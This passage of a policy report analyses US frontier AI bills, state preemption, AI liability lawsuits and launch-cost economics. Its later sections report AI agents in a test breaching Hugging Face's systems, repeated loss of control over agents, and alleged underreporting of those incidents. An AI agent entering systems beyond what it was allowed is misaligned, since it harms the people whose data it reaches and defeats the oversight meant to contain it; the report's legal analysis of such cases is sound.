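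The spending test would cover some well-funded labs that the states' $500 million revenue test does not, although a lab with almost no sales would still be exempt from the heavier duties. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less training compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt. State reporting rules are narrower because they have an injury requirement. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term.

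The maximum penalty is $1 million, similar to California's, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million.

The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The June draft also contained this kind of power, which Bullock considers a major improvement on state law. He points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily. California cannot realistically demand more, but a federal agency with that power could.

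### Private auditors or government tests

The FRONTIER Act relies on two kinds of private checks. Every large developer would need a yearly audit to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

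The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring large medical advances could therefore pass with a higher risk than one that only writes advertisements. The bill includes no method for comparing benefits with a small chance of mass casualties, so the under secretary and the verifiers would have to develop one.

Licensing verifiers could prevent the problem that Bullock expects in Illinois, where auditors may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its verifier, but a verifier could lose its licence if it lost its independence or approved inadequately protected models.

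However, the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fear of lawsuits helps keep other auditors careful, but the bill would have to rely mostly on the threat of losing a licence.

A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether they were adequate. The bill penalises developers that skip these steps, but it doesn't expressly require them to follow the verifier's recommendations. Bullock criticised the June draft for a similar gap. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

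Supporters of government testing doubt that private companies can do the testing yet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for such checks exists, so the government should do the work first and gradually transfer it to approved companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. In October she published six principles that include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

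Government laboratories can use classified knowledge about weapons, and their income does not depend on the developer they are testing, but their capacity is less certain. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft, which would have raised it to $100 million. The FRONTIER Act also depends on capacity that does not yet exist, because its verification duty starts only a year after the first verifier with room for clients receives a licence.

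The choice affects product launches mainly through their timing. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a backlog at the Energy Department could hold up every new frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess a company continuously, and the company can release a model during the assessment.

### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use. The secretary would first have to determine that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk on roughly the scale that the state laws use. A model that gives bad medical advice to individual patients would not normally qualify.

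The process has three steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

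Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence. The judge would then ask only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, and could not substitute their own view of the risk. Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to 10 years in prison.

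An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on its output. A competitor that had trained its own model independently could keep selling it. An order would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public, because people who had downloaded them could keep using their copies.

The bill would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. This would give developers fixed deadlines, access to the evidence and eventually a chance to challenge the order in court, none of which they can count on now. But an official who gave a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign users, could argue that the limit did not apply.

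The Senate negotiators are considering a broader power to block the release of models that the government considers "unsafe", according to Rozen's sources, who do not mention a requirement that the danger be imminent. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. No text has appeared yet, so it is unclear whether the government would have to justify a block before the release date or could stop a launch and defend the decision later.

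### Why "regulating development" is hard to define

The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its definition of development covered what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft would have left in place laws that apply to everyone and laws about what happens after deployment.

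Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt others, such as a California law that requires summaries of training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself made no such distinction. Either way, states could no longer enforce their own rules, even if a federal rule resembled them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft's language could preempt the three frontier laws.

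The harder cases are state laws that affect development without being mainly about frontier safety. Bullock found no existing preemption law that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. They might ask only whether a state law's wording names AI development, or they might look at its practical effect and ask whether companies could obey it without changing how they develop models.

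Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect, because they have usually stopped states from avoiding preemption through clever drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred states from adding rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of certain meat instead, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it had the effect of regulating how slaughterhouses operate.

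A Texas law known as TRAIGA forbids companies, among other things, to build AI systems meant to create illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. Because the law explicitly covers development, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override it under either reading. Texas could still have prosecuted people who made such images under its general criminal law, but it would have lost its specific rule against companies that build systems to make them.

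Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is harder to classify. It protects children who use chatbots by placing duties on the businesses that operate them. A court that looked only at the wording would uphold the law, but a court that looked at its effect would have to consider how operators could comply. If they could do so by filtering a chatbot's answers, without changing the model, the court would probably uphold the law. If filters failed and only retraining worked, federal law could override it. The Act's validity could therefore change as filters improved.

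The difficulty affects developers as well as states. A developer that ignored the Idaho law because it expected a court to strike it down could owe penalties if the court upheld it. A developer that complied might retrain a model unnecessarily if the court struck the law down.

### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The FRONTIER Act replaces the disputed phrase with a list of three areas in which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit or verify how developers manage those risks, and reporting safety incidents to governments. The bill expressly protects state laws on children's safety and general laws that do not target AI developers. States could also keep regulating businesses that use AI.

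Both test cases are easier to decide under this list. The Texas ban doesn't concern catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, and Idaho's law protects minors, so both should survive. California's training-data law probably would too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors aimed the clause at the three frontier laws.

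The bill appears to override existing state laws such as SB 53, though a state might argue that such a law imposes no "new" obligation. The bill also stops states from enforcing such rules, and its sponsors named SB 53 as a target. California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers is more likely to survive because it falls outside all three areas.

A more important question is whether a state could ban developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done. The list covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but not a general duty to make models safe. A state could not require an official or auditor to approve a model before release, but it might still be able to require reasonable care and sue a company that failed to take it. Developers would probably argue that such a law interfered with the commerce secretary's power to decide which models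 are too dangerous. If courts sided with the states, the bill would override their disclosure laws but allow much stricter ones.

The ban on state rules would also apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit, and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce duties that have applied since January 2026, with no equivalent federal duty yet in force. Congress could avoid this by starting preemption on the same day as the federal duties.

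### One national rule or stricter state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single standard instead of what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, calls a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues this in more detail in his own model statute, warning that differing rules on how companies design, train and release models fragment safety practices and hold back innovation, especially at start-ups and in open-source communities.

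This argument is stronger for future laws than for current ones. The three frontier laws largely overlap and require little of start-ups, but start-ups would face a heavier burden if ten states each required different tests before release.

Bullock also argues for a federal law because only the federal government has the expertise and resources to supervise frontier AI if it becomes a serious threat to national security, and it needs years to build that capacity. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but it does not show that the law must override the states, because Congress could build the same capacity while letting states add their own requirements.

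Supporters of state authority want a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored proposals that would override state laws and proposals that would preserve them.

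Their best argument is that states act faster than Congress, having passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none. If a federal law stopped states from acting and Congress then failed to update it, rules written for the models of 2026 could still govern much more capable ones years later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, likewise describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches to AI legislation.

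States also worry about weak federal enforcement. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this concern by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties if they sign up to receive developers' reports, though states could not change those duties. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

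Some groups that prefer state authority would accept narrow preemption in return for strong federal duties. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but backed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. It also signed the September letter asking for a federal floor. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption, but he called trading state frontier laws directly for equivalent federal ones "a very reasonable compromise".

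The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade and overrides far fewer laws than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, a safeguard that would have given states their powers back if Congress did nothing.

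## Who pays for harm caused by AI in the US?

No federal statute makes AI developers generally liable for injuries, so victims in the US mostly sue under state tort law. They usually have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, without the presumptions that will help victims in the EU. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against a chatbot company, but the parties agreed to settle before a jury decided who was responsible. Many newer suits, most of them against OpenAI, are at an early stage.

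### What a victim has to prove

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Families in this position can bring three main kinds of claim, though the details vary by state.

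| Claim | What the victim must prove | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the victim care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | Courts have no settled standard for how to train and test a model |
| Design defect | The product's design made it unsafe and caused the harm | The model or app must count as a product, and nobody designed the particular answer |
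| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Users already see general warnings that chatbots make mistakes |

California courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known suit against the company, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater. Many other states expect the victim to identify a safer design that the company could have used.

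In the epilepsy case, the obvious alternative is a chatbot that refuses to write medication schedules. OpenAI could reply that such a chatbot would also turn away people who have no doctor to ask. OpenAI would find it harder to argue against a narrower safeguard, such as refusing only when a drug is dangerous to stop.

Victims usually bring negligence and product liability claims together. The suits against OpenAI also allege that it rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing, according to the National Law Review. That allegation matters most for the negligence claims, which depend on what the company did.

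### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. A chatbot's answer resembles the book's contents, but the software that generates it is more like a machine.

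The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who used the Character.AI companion app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal district judge in Orlando refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This distinction would be hard to apply to the epilepsy case, because the family could call the missing safeguard a design flaw and OpenAI could say the complaint is about the content of an answer.

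A company that convinces a court its software is not a product can still face a trial for negligence. In October 2023, the Los Angeles court handling suits over social media addiction ruled that the platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence.

For developers that supply models to other businesses, the most important part of the *Garcia* ruling is that the judge let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. A developer that only sells standard access to its model does much less, so *Garcia* gives victims less help against it, though it could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

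### When the user or someone else does the harm

Causation will probably decide many of the suicide cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

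Earlier risk factors do not defeat the claim by themselves, because under California law the company's failure need only have been a substantial factor in the death. The company can cite the 100 warnings as evidence that a safeguard worked, but the family can argue that a system that recognised the danger so often should have ended the conversation or alerted someone.

When someone uses AI to hurt another person, a victim who sues the AI company must first show that it owed them a duty of care. US law normally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. A company may have such a duty if its own conduct increased the danger, or if it had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), for instance, California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

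A federal court in Florida has to apply these principles to a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If ChatGPT gave him real help, a victim can argue that OpenAI's own product increased the danger, and the comparison with therapists matters less. The case depends much more on what OpenAI knew if ChatGPT only gave him information he could have found in any library.

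If liability depends on what a company knew, closer monitoring of conversations would make it easier for victims to prove that the company knew of a threat. A company that avoids monitoring for this reason could face a claim that failing to monitor was itself negligent.

OpenAI can less easily deny knowing about a danger when a victim warns it directly. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her compensation.

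### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of this, a person defamed in a user's forum post usually cannot sue the forum. The protection does not cover information that the company helped to create.

Section 230 probably does not protect the new sentences a chatbot produces, because no third party provided them. AI developers could argue that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. The developer of a search tool that quotes a web page word for word would have a stronger claim to protection. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*.

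Social media companies have lost important rulings on Section 230, even though they have a better claim to its protection than chatbot developers because their users write the posts. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a suit over a young user's addiction, Judge Carolyn Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) rejected Meta's request to dispose of the claims before trial, including its Section 230 argument. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 3-0 against Meta and TikTok, which had claimed immunity from thousands of addiction suits (Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026)).

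### The First Amendment

Chatbot developers have relied more on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that the amendment protects speech regardless of who or what produces it, and that users have a right to receive it. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia's lawyers replied by citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1980s case in which the court found that a talking cat had no right to free speech.

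The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Her decision applied only to that stage of the case, and in July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected that the decision broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

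FIRE's concern is reasonable, because people use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and the threat of damages could lead companies to block lawful discussion. But some claims would survive even if output is speech. A rule requiring age checks, for example, does not depend on what a chatbot says. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that tries to block criminal use would be in a much better position.

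The Florida State shooting case could produce the next ruling on the First Amendment defence. In October 2026 the widow suing OpenAI argued that the company could not use it to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Agents that enter other companies' systems

When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the victim can also use anti-hacking laws, but these require that a person gained access. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops for customers. In March 2026, a district judge barred the agent from password-protected accounts. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out that order, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). The court called the agent "a tool, not a person",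 according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and reached the same result under California's anti-hacking law.

The decision depended partly on how the software sent information through the customer's own device. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether developers can be liable in tort for their agents.

Treating an AI agent as only a tool may hurt OpenAI in the litigation over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents in a test, with no customer directing them, so their actions would most likely be attributed to OpenAI.

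Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29. The suit cites a California law in force since January 2026 that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The nonprofit still faces two obstacles. California's anti-hacking law requires the defendant to act "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The law also lets only the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue, and the nonprofit is neither. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim, and could also sue for negligence, but its losses may be modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed five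 customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data.

California's own suit over the attack does not depend on proving individual losses. The attorney general is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

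Other developers face the same uncertainty. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### What courts have decided so far

The 2026 rulings settle some procedural disputes and one about access to computers. They do not settle how much care a frontier developer owes or whether a model alone counts as a product.

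| Case | Court | Latest known step | Nature of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal district court, Florida | Agreement to settle, January 2026 | Settlement, after a 2025 ruling that let most claims proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related suits | San Francisco Superior Court | Order to coordinate the cases, February 2026 | Procedural ruling |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal district court, California | Refusal to pause or dismiss the case, April 2026 | Procedural ruling |
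| Florida State University shooting | Federal district court, Florida | Arguments on dismissal, October 2026 | Allegations and defences |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | Florida circuit court | Suit filed, June 2026 | Allegations |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Ninth Circuit | Injunction thrown out, August 2026 | Ruling on anti-hacking law |
| Nonprofit's suit over Hugging Face | San Francisco Superior Court | Suit filed, September 2026 | Allegations |
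| *California v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | Suit filed, November 2026 | Allegations |

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including *Garcia* (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed *Garcia* but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), and it later extended the deadline. A settlement compensates a family without establishing that the company was at fault. The 2025 ruling can still persuade other judges, but it does not bind them.

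The San Francisco order brought 12 suits together and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The parties should not have to argue the same questions 12 times, so one judge's view of whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all the families.

*Lyons* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. His estate and hers have both sued OpenAI, one in federal court and the other in state court. OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the man's conversations with ChatGPT.

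Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

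### Safety frameworks and statutes as evidence

A developer's published safety framework can help a victim prove negligence. If the framework lists a danger, the company can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If the company skipped a test it had promised in the framework, the jury can treat that as evidence of carelessness.

But a company's own rules do not normally set the legal standard. If they did, a developer that promised ten tests and ran nine could be worse off than a rival that promised none. Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for sending them out without working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply radios. A victim could likewise argue that every frontier developer was testing too little.

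California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards (California Department of Justice). If the state proves a deceptive business practice, it does not need to show that breaking those policies injured anyone.

Breaking a safety statute can be stronger evidence than breaking a company policy. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, California courts presume carelessness if four conditions hold:

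- The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The law was meant to prevent that kind of event.
- The victim was among the people it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

The new frontier laws will rarely meet all four conditions. Suppose a developer skips a biological-weapons test that it promised in its framework under SB 53, and a terrorist then uses the model to kill 100 people. SB 53 is meant to prevent such disasters, so the victims' families would have a good argument if they could prove that the test would have stopped the attack. The parents in the epilepsy case could not use SB 53 this way, because one death from medical advice is not the kind of catastrophe it addresses. A company that reports an incident late also breaks the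 law, but the delay will seldom have caused the victim's injury.

New York's and Illinois's frontier laws add another difficulty because they ban private suits over a breach. Developers will argue that a negligence claim based on the same breach evades that ban. Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, which a jury may find is outweighed by other evidence.

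Older statutes may be more useful to victims. Four of the eight suits that lawyers described when seeking coordination in San Francisco rely on negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). All eight began before SB 53 took effect. The parents in the epilepsy case say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, which could also support a negligence per se argument.

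### A federal product-liability claim

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). It would classify AI systems as products and restrict contract terms that waive a developer's liability. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

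Its main advantage is that victims would no longer have to argue in each state over whether software is a product. The parents in the epilepsy case would only need to argue about whether ChatGPT was defective and whether the defect caused the death. The duty of care under discussion in the Senate would not help victims in this way, because it concerns catastrophic risks and relies on officials to enforce it.

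The best objection is that a judge would still have to decide the hardest question, which is when a bad answer makes a model defective even though most of its answers are good. Developers may not know how to prevent the bad answer without losing many good ones. Companies would not get a single national standard in return, because states could keep stricter rules.

### Shields for developers that meet safety standards

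Other bills, including the Illinois bill on "critical harms", would reduce liability for developers that meet certain conditions. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about the model's abilities and limits. Neither bill has become law.

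Supporters can say that a liability shield rewards openness and gives companies a standard they can meet before a disaster, instead of one a jury works out afterwards. This argument is strongest for the RISE Act, because a trained professional can check the output and remains liable to the client. A patient who consulted a chatbot directly would keep the right to sue its developer.

The Illinois bill is harder to defend because it would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in the largest disasters, where developers have the most reason to take care. The safety protocol that developers would have to publish in return may also be weak. A liability shield would be safer if an independent body had to approve the standard, or if compliance created only a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut.

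### Strict liability and larger damages for catastrophic risk

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Victims would then not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the system was defective.

The argument for this is that negligence law only gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would know to require. For frontier models, the most valuable precautions may not exist yet. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model causes has a reason to invent them, or to delay the model until it has.

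Opponents can answer that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps researchers find a cure, most of the value goes to patients and other companies, so making the developer pay for every harm could discourage useful releases. Courts also usually reserve this kind of liability for uncommon activities. Training a frontier model may count as uncommon, but using a chatbot at work does not.

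Even strict liability cannot deter a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a larger danger. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage, and its release also carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $10 million. If such a release typically leads to one smaller case, the developer would pay $10 million in punitive damages on top of the $1 million.

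This would make developers pay for extreme risks while they still have the money. But nobody can measure a 1-in-100,000 risk from a new model with much confidence. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the extra payment would be $1 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and even the $10 million award in this example would exceed that ratio.

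## How do duties and liability enter a decision to launch or invest?

A company deciding whether to release a model weighs its expected income against possible fines, compensation and lost business. For a large developer, a few months' delay can cost far more than compliance. Liability gives companies an adequate reason to be careful only if victims can prove their claims and the company can afford to pay. Companies can shift some of the risk to others through contracts and insurance, but insurers are removing AI from many ordinary policies and could not cover the full losses from the largest disasters.

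### When liability makes a company careful

Expected liability is the probability of harm times the damages times the chance that the developer has to pay them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing €500 million of damage, and extra testing would cut that chance to 1%. If victims were certain to win in court, the testing would lower the developer's expected liability from €10 million to €5 million. The developer would pay up to €5 million for the testing, which is also the average harm it prevents.

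Under ideal conditions, liability leads a company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines what happens when conditions are not ideal. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.

Developers have less incentive to test if victims have trouble proving their claims. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the same testing, which prevents €5 million of expected harm, saves it only €1.25 million. The developer will skip the testing if it costs €2 million. The EU's new presumptions of defect and causation make payment more likely, so they strengthen the incentive to test.

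The incentive also weakens if the damages exceed what the company owns, making it what economists call "judgment-proof". A start-up with €100 million can lose no more than that, so the testing saves it at most €1 million. Limited assets can sometimes make a company more careful, because it pays for precautions with money it might otherwise lose in court. But Trout notes that this effect matters little for unlikely disasters.

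Trout asked which frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could. Smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors being willing to put in more money. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but the company has since taken in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, so it might still need its investors' money to pay the damages.

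Customers can punish a developer without going to court by switching to a rival. A hospital attacked with the help of a model may never have been a customer, so it may not have that option. Liability therefore matters most for large accidents that hurt outsiders, but these are also the accidents most likely to bankrupt the developer, leaving it unable to pay full damages. Safety duties can fill part of this gap because officials can enforce them while the company still has money.

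### An invented launch decision

Suppose a developer with €30 billion in yearly turnover has a new model ready and expects an EU launch to earn €50 million a month after running costs. Its lawyers want three more months to finish the work the AI Act requires. All figures in this example are invented except the limit on the fine.

Waiting costs the company €150 million. If it launches now, the largest fine for breaching a frontier developer's duties is 3% of turnover, or €900 million. Waiting pays only if the chance of that fine is more than 150/900, or about 17%. (Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of turnover, according to AI Audits EU, but this launch does not involve one.)

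A breach could cost the company more than the fine. Suppose it also led to €300 million in compensation claims, a six-month withdrawal from the EU market and €600 million in lost business elsewhere.

| What the company would lose | Total loss | Waiting pays if the chance of that loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum fine | €900 million | 17% |
| The fine and compensation | €1.2 billion | 12.5% |
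| The fine, compensation and a six-month withdrawal | €1.5 billion | 10% |
| All of these and lost business elsewhere | €2.1 billion | 7% |

The maximum fine may be unrealistic. If the company expected a fine of €100 million and no other losses, launching would always be cheaper than waiting. If it also expected the other losses, waiting would be cheaper if the chance were above 11.5%. A company that fears withdrawal or lost customers may therefore delay a launch even if it expects only a modest fine.

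The calculation also assumes that three months of work would remove the risk completely. If the work only cut the chance of a maximum fine from 30% to 15%, it would save €135 million on average, which is less than the wait would cost. Better documents would not prevent an injury, so the wait would reduce compensation claims only if the company used it to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

Competition makes waiting more expensive. If a rival used the three months to win customers worth another €150 million, the threshold for the fine alone would double to 33%. Some customers might buy later, which would make waiting cheaper, but developers replace their models so often that they probably lose most of the delayed sales for good.

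The probability of a fine is the hardest number to estimate, because the European Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet.

### What compliance itself costs

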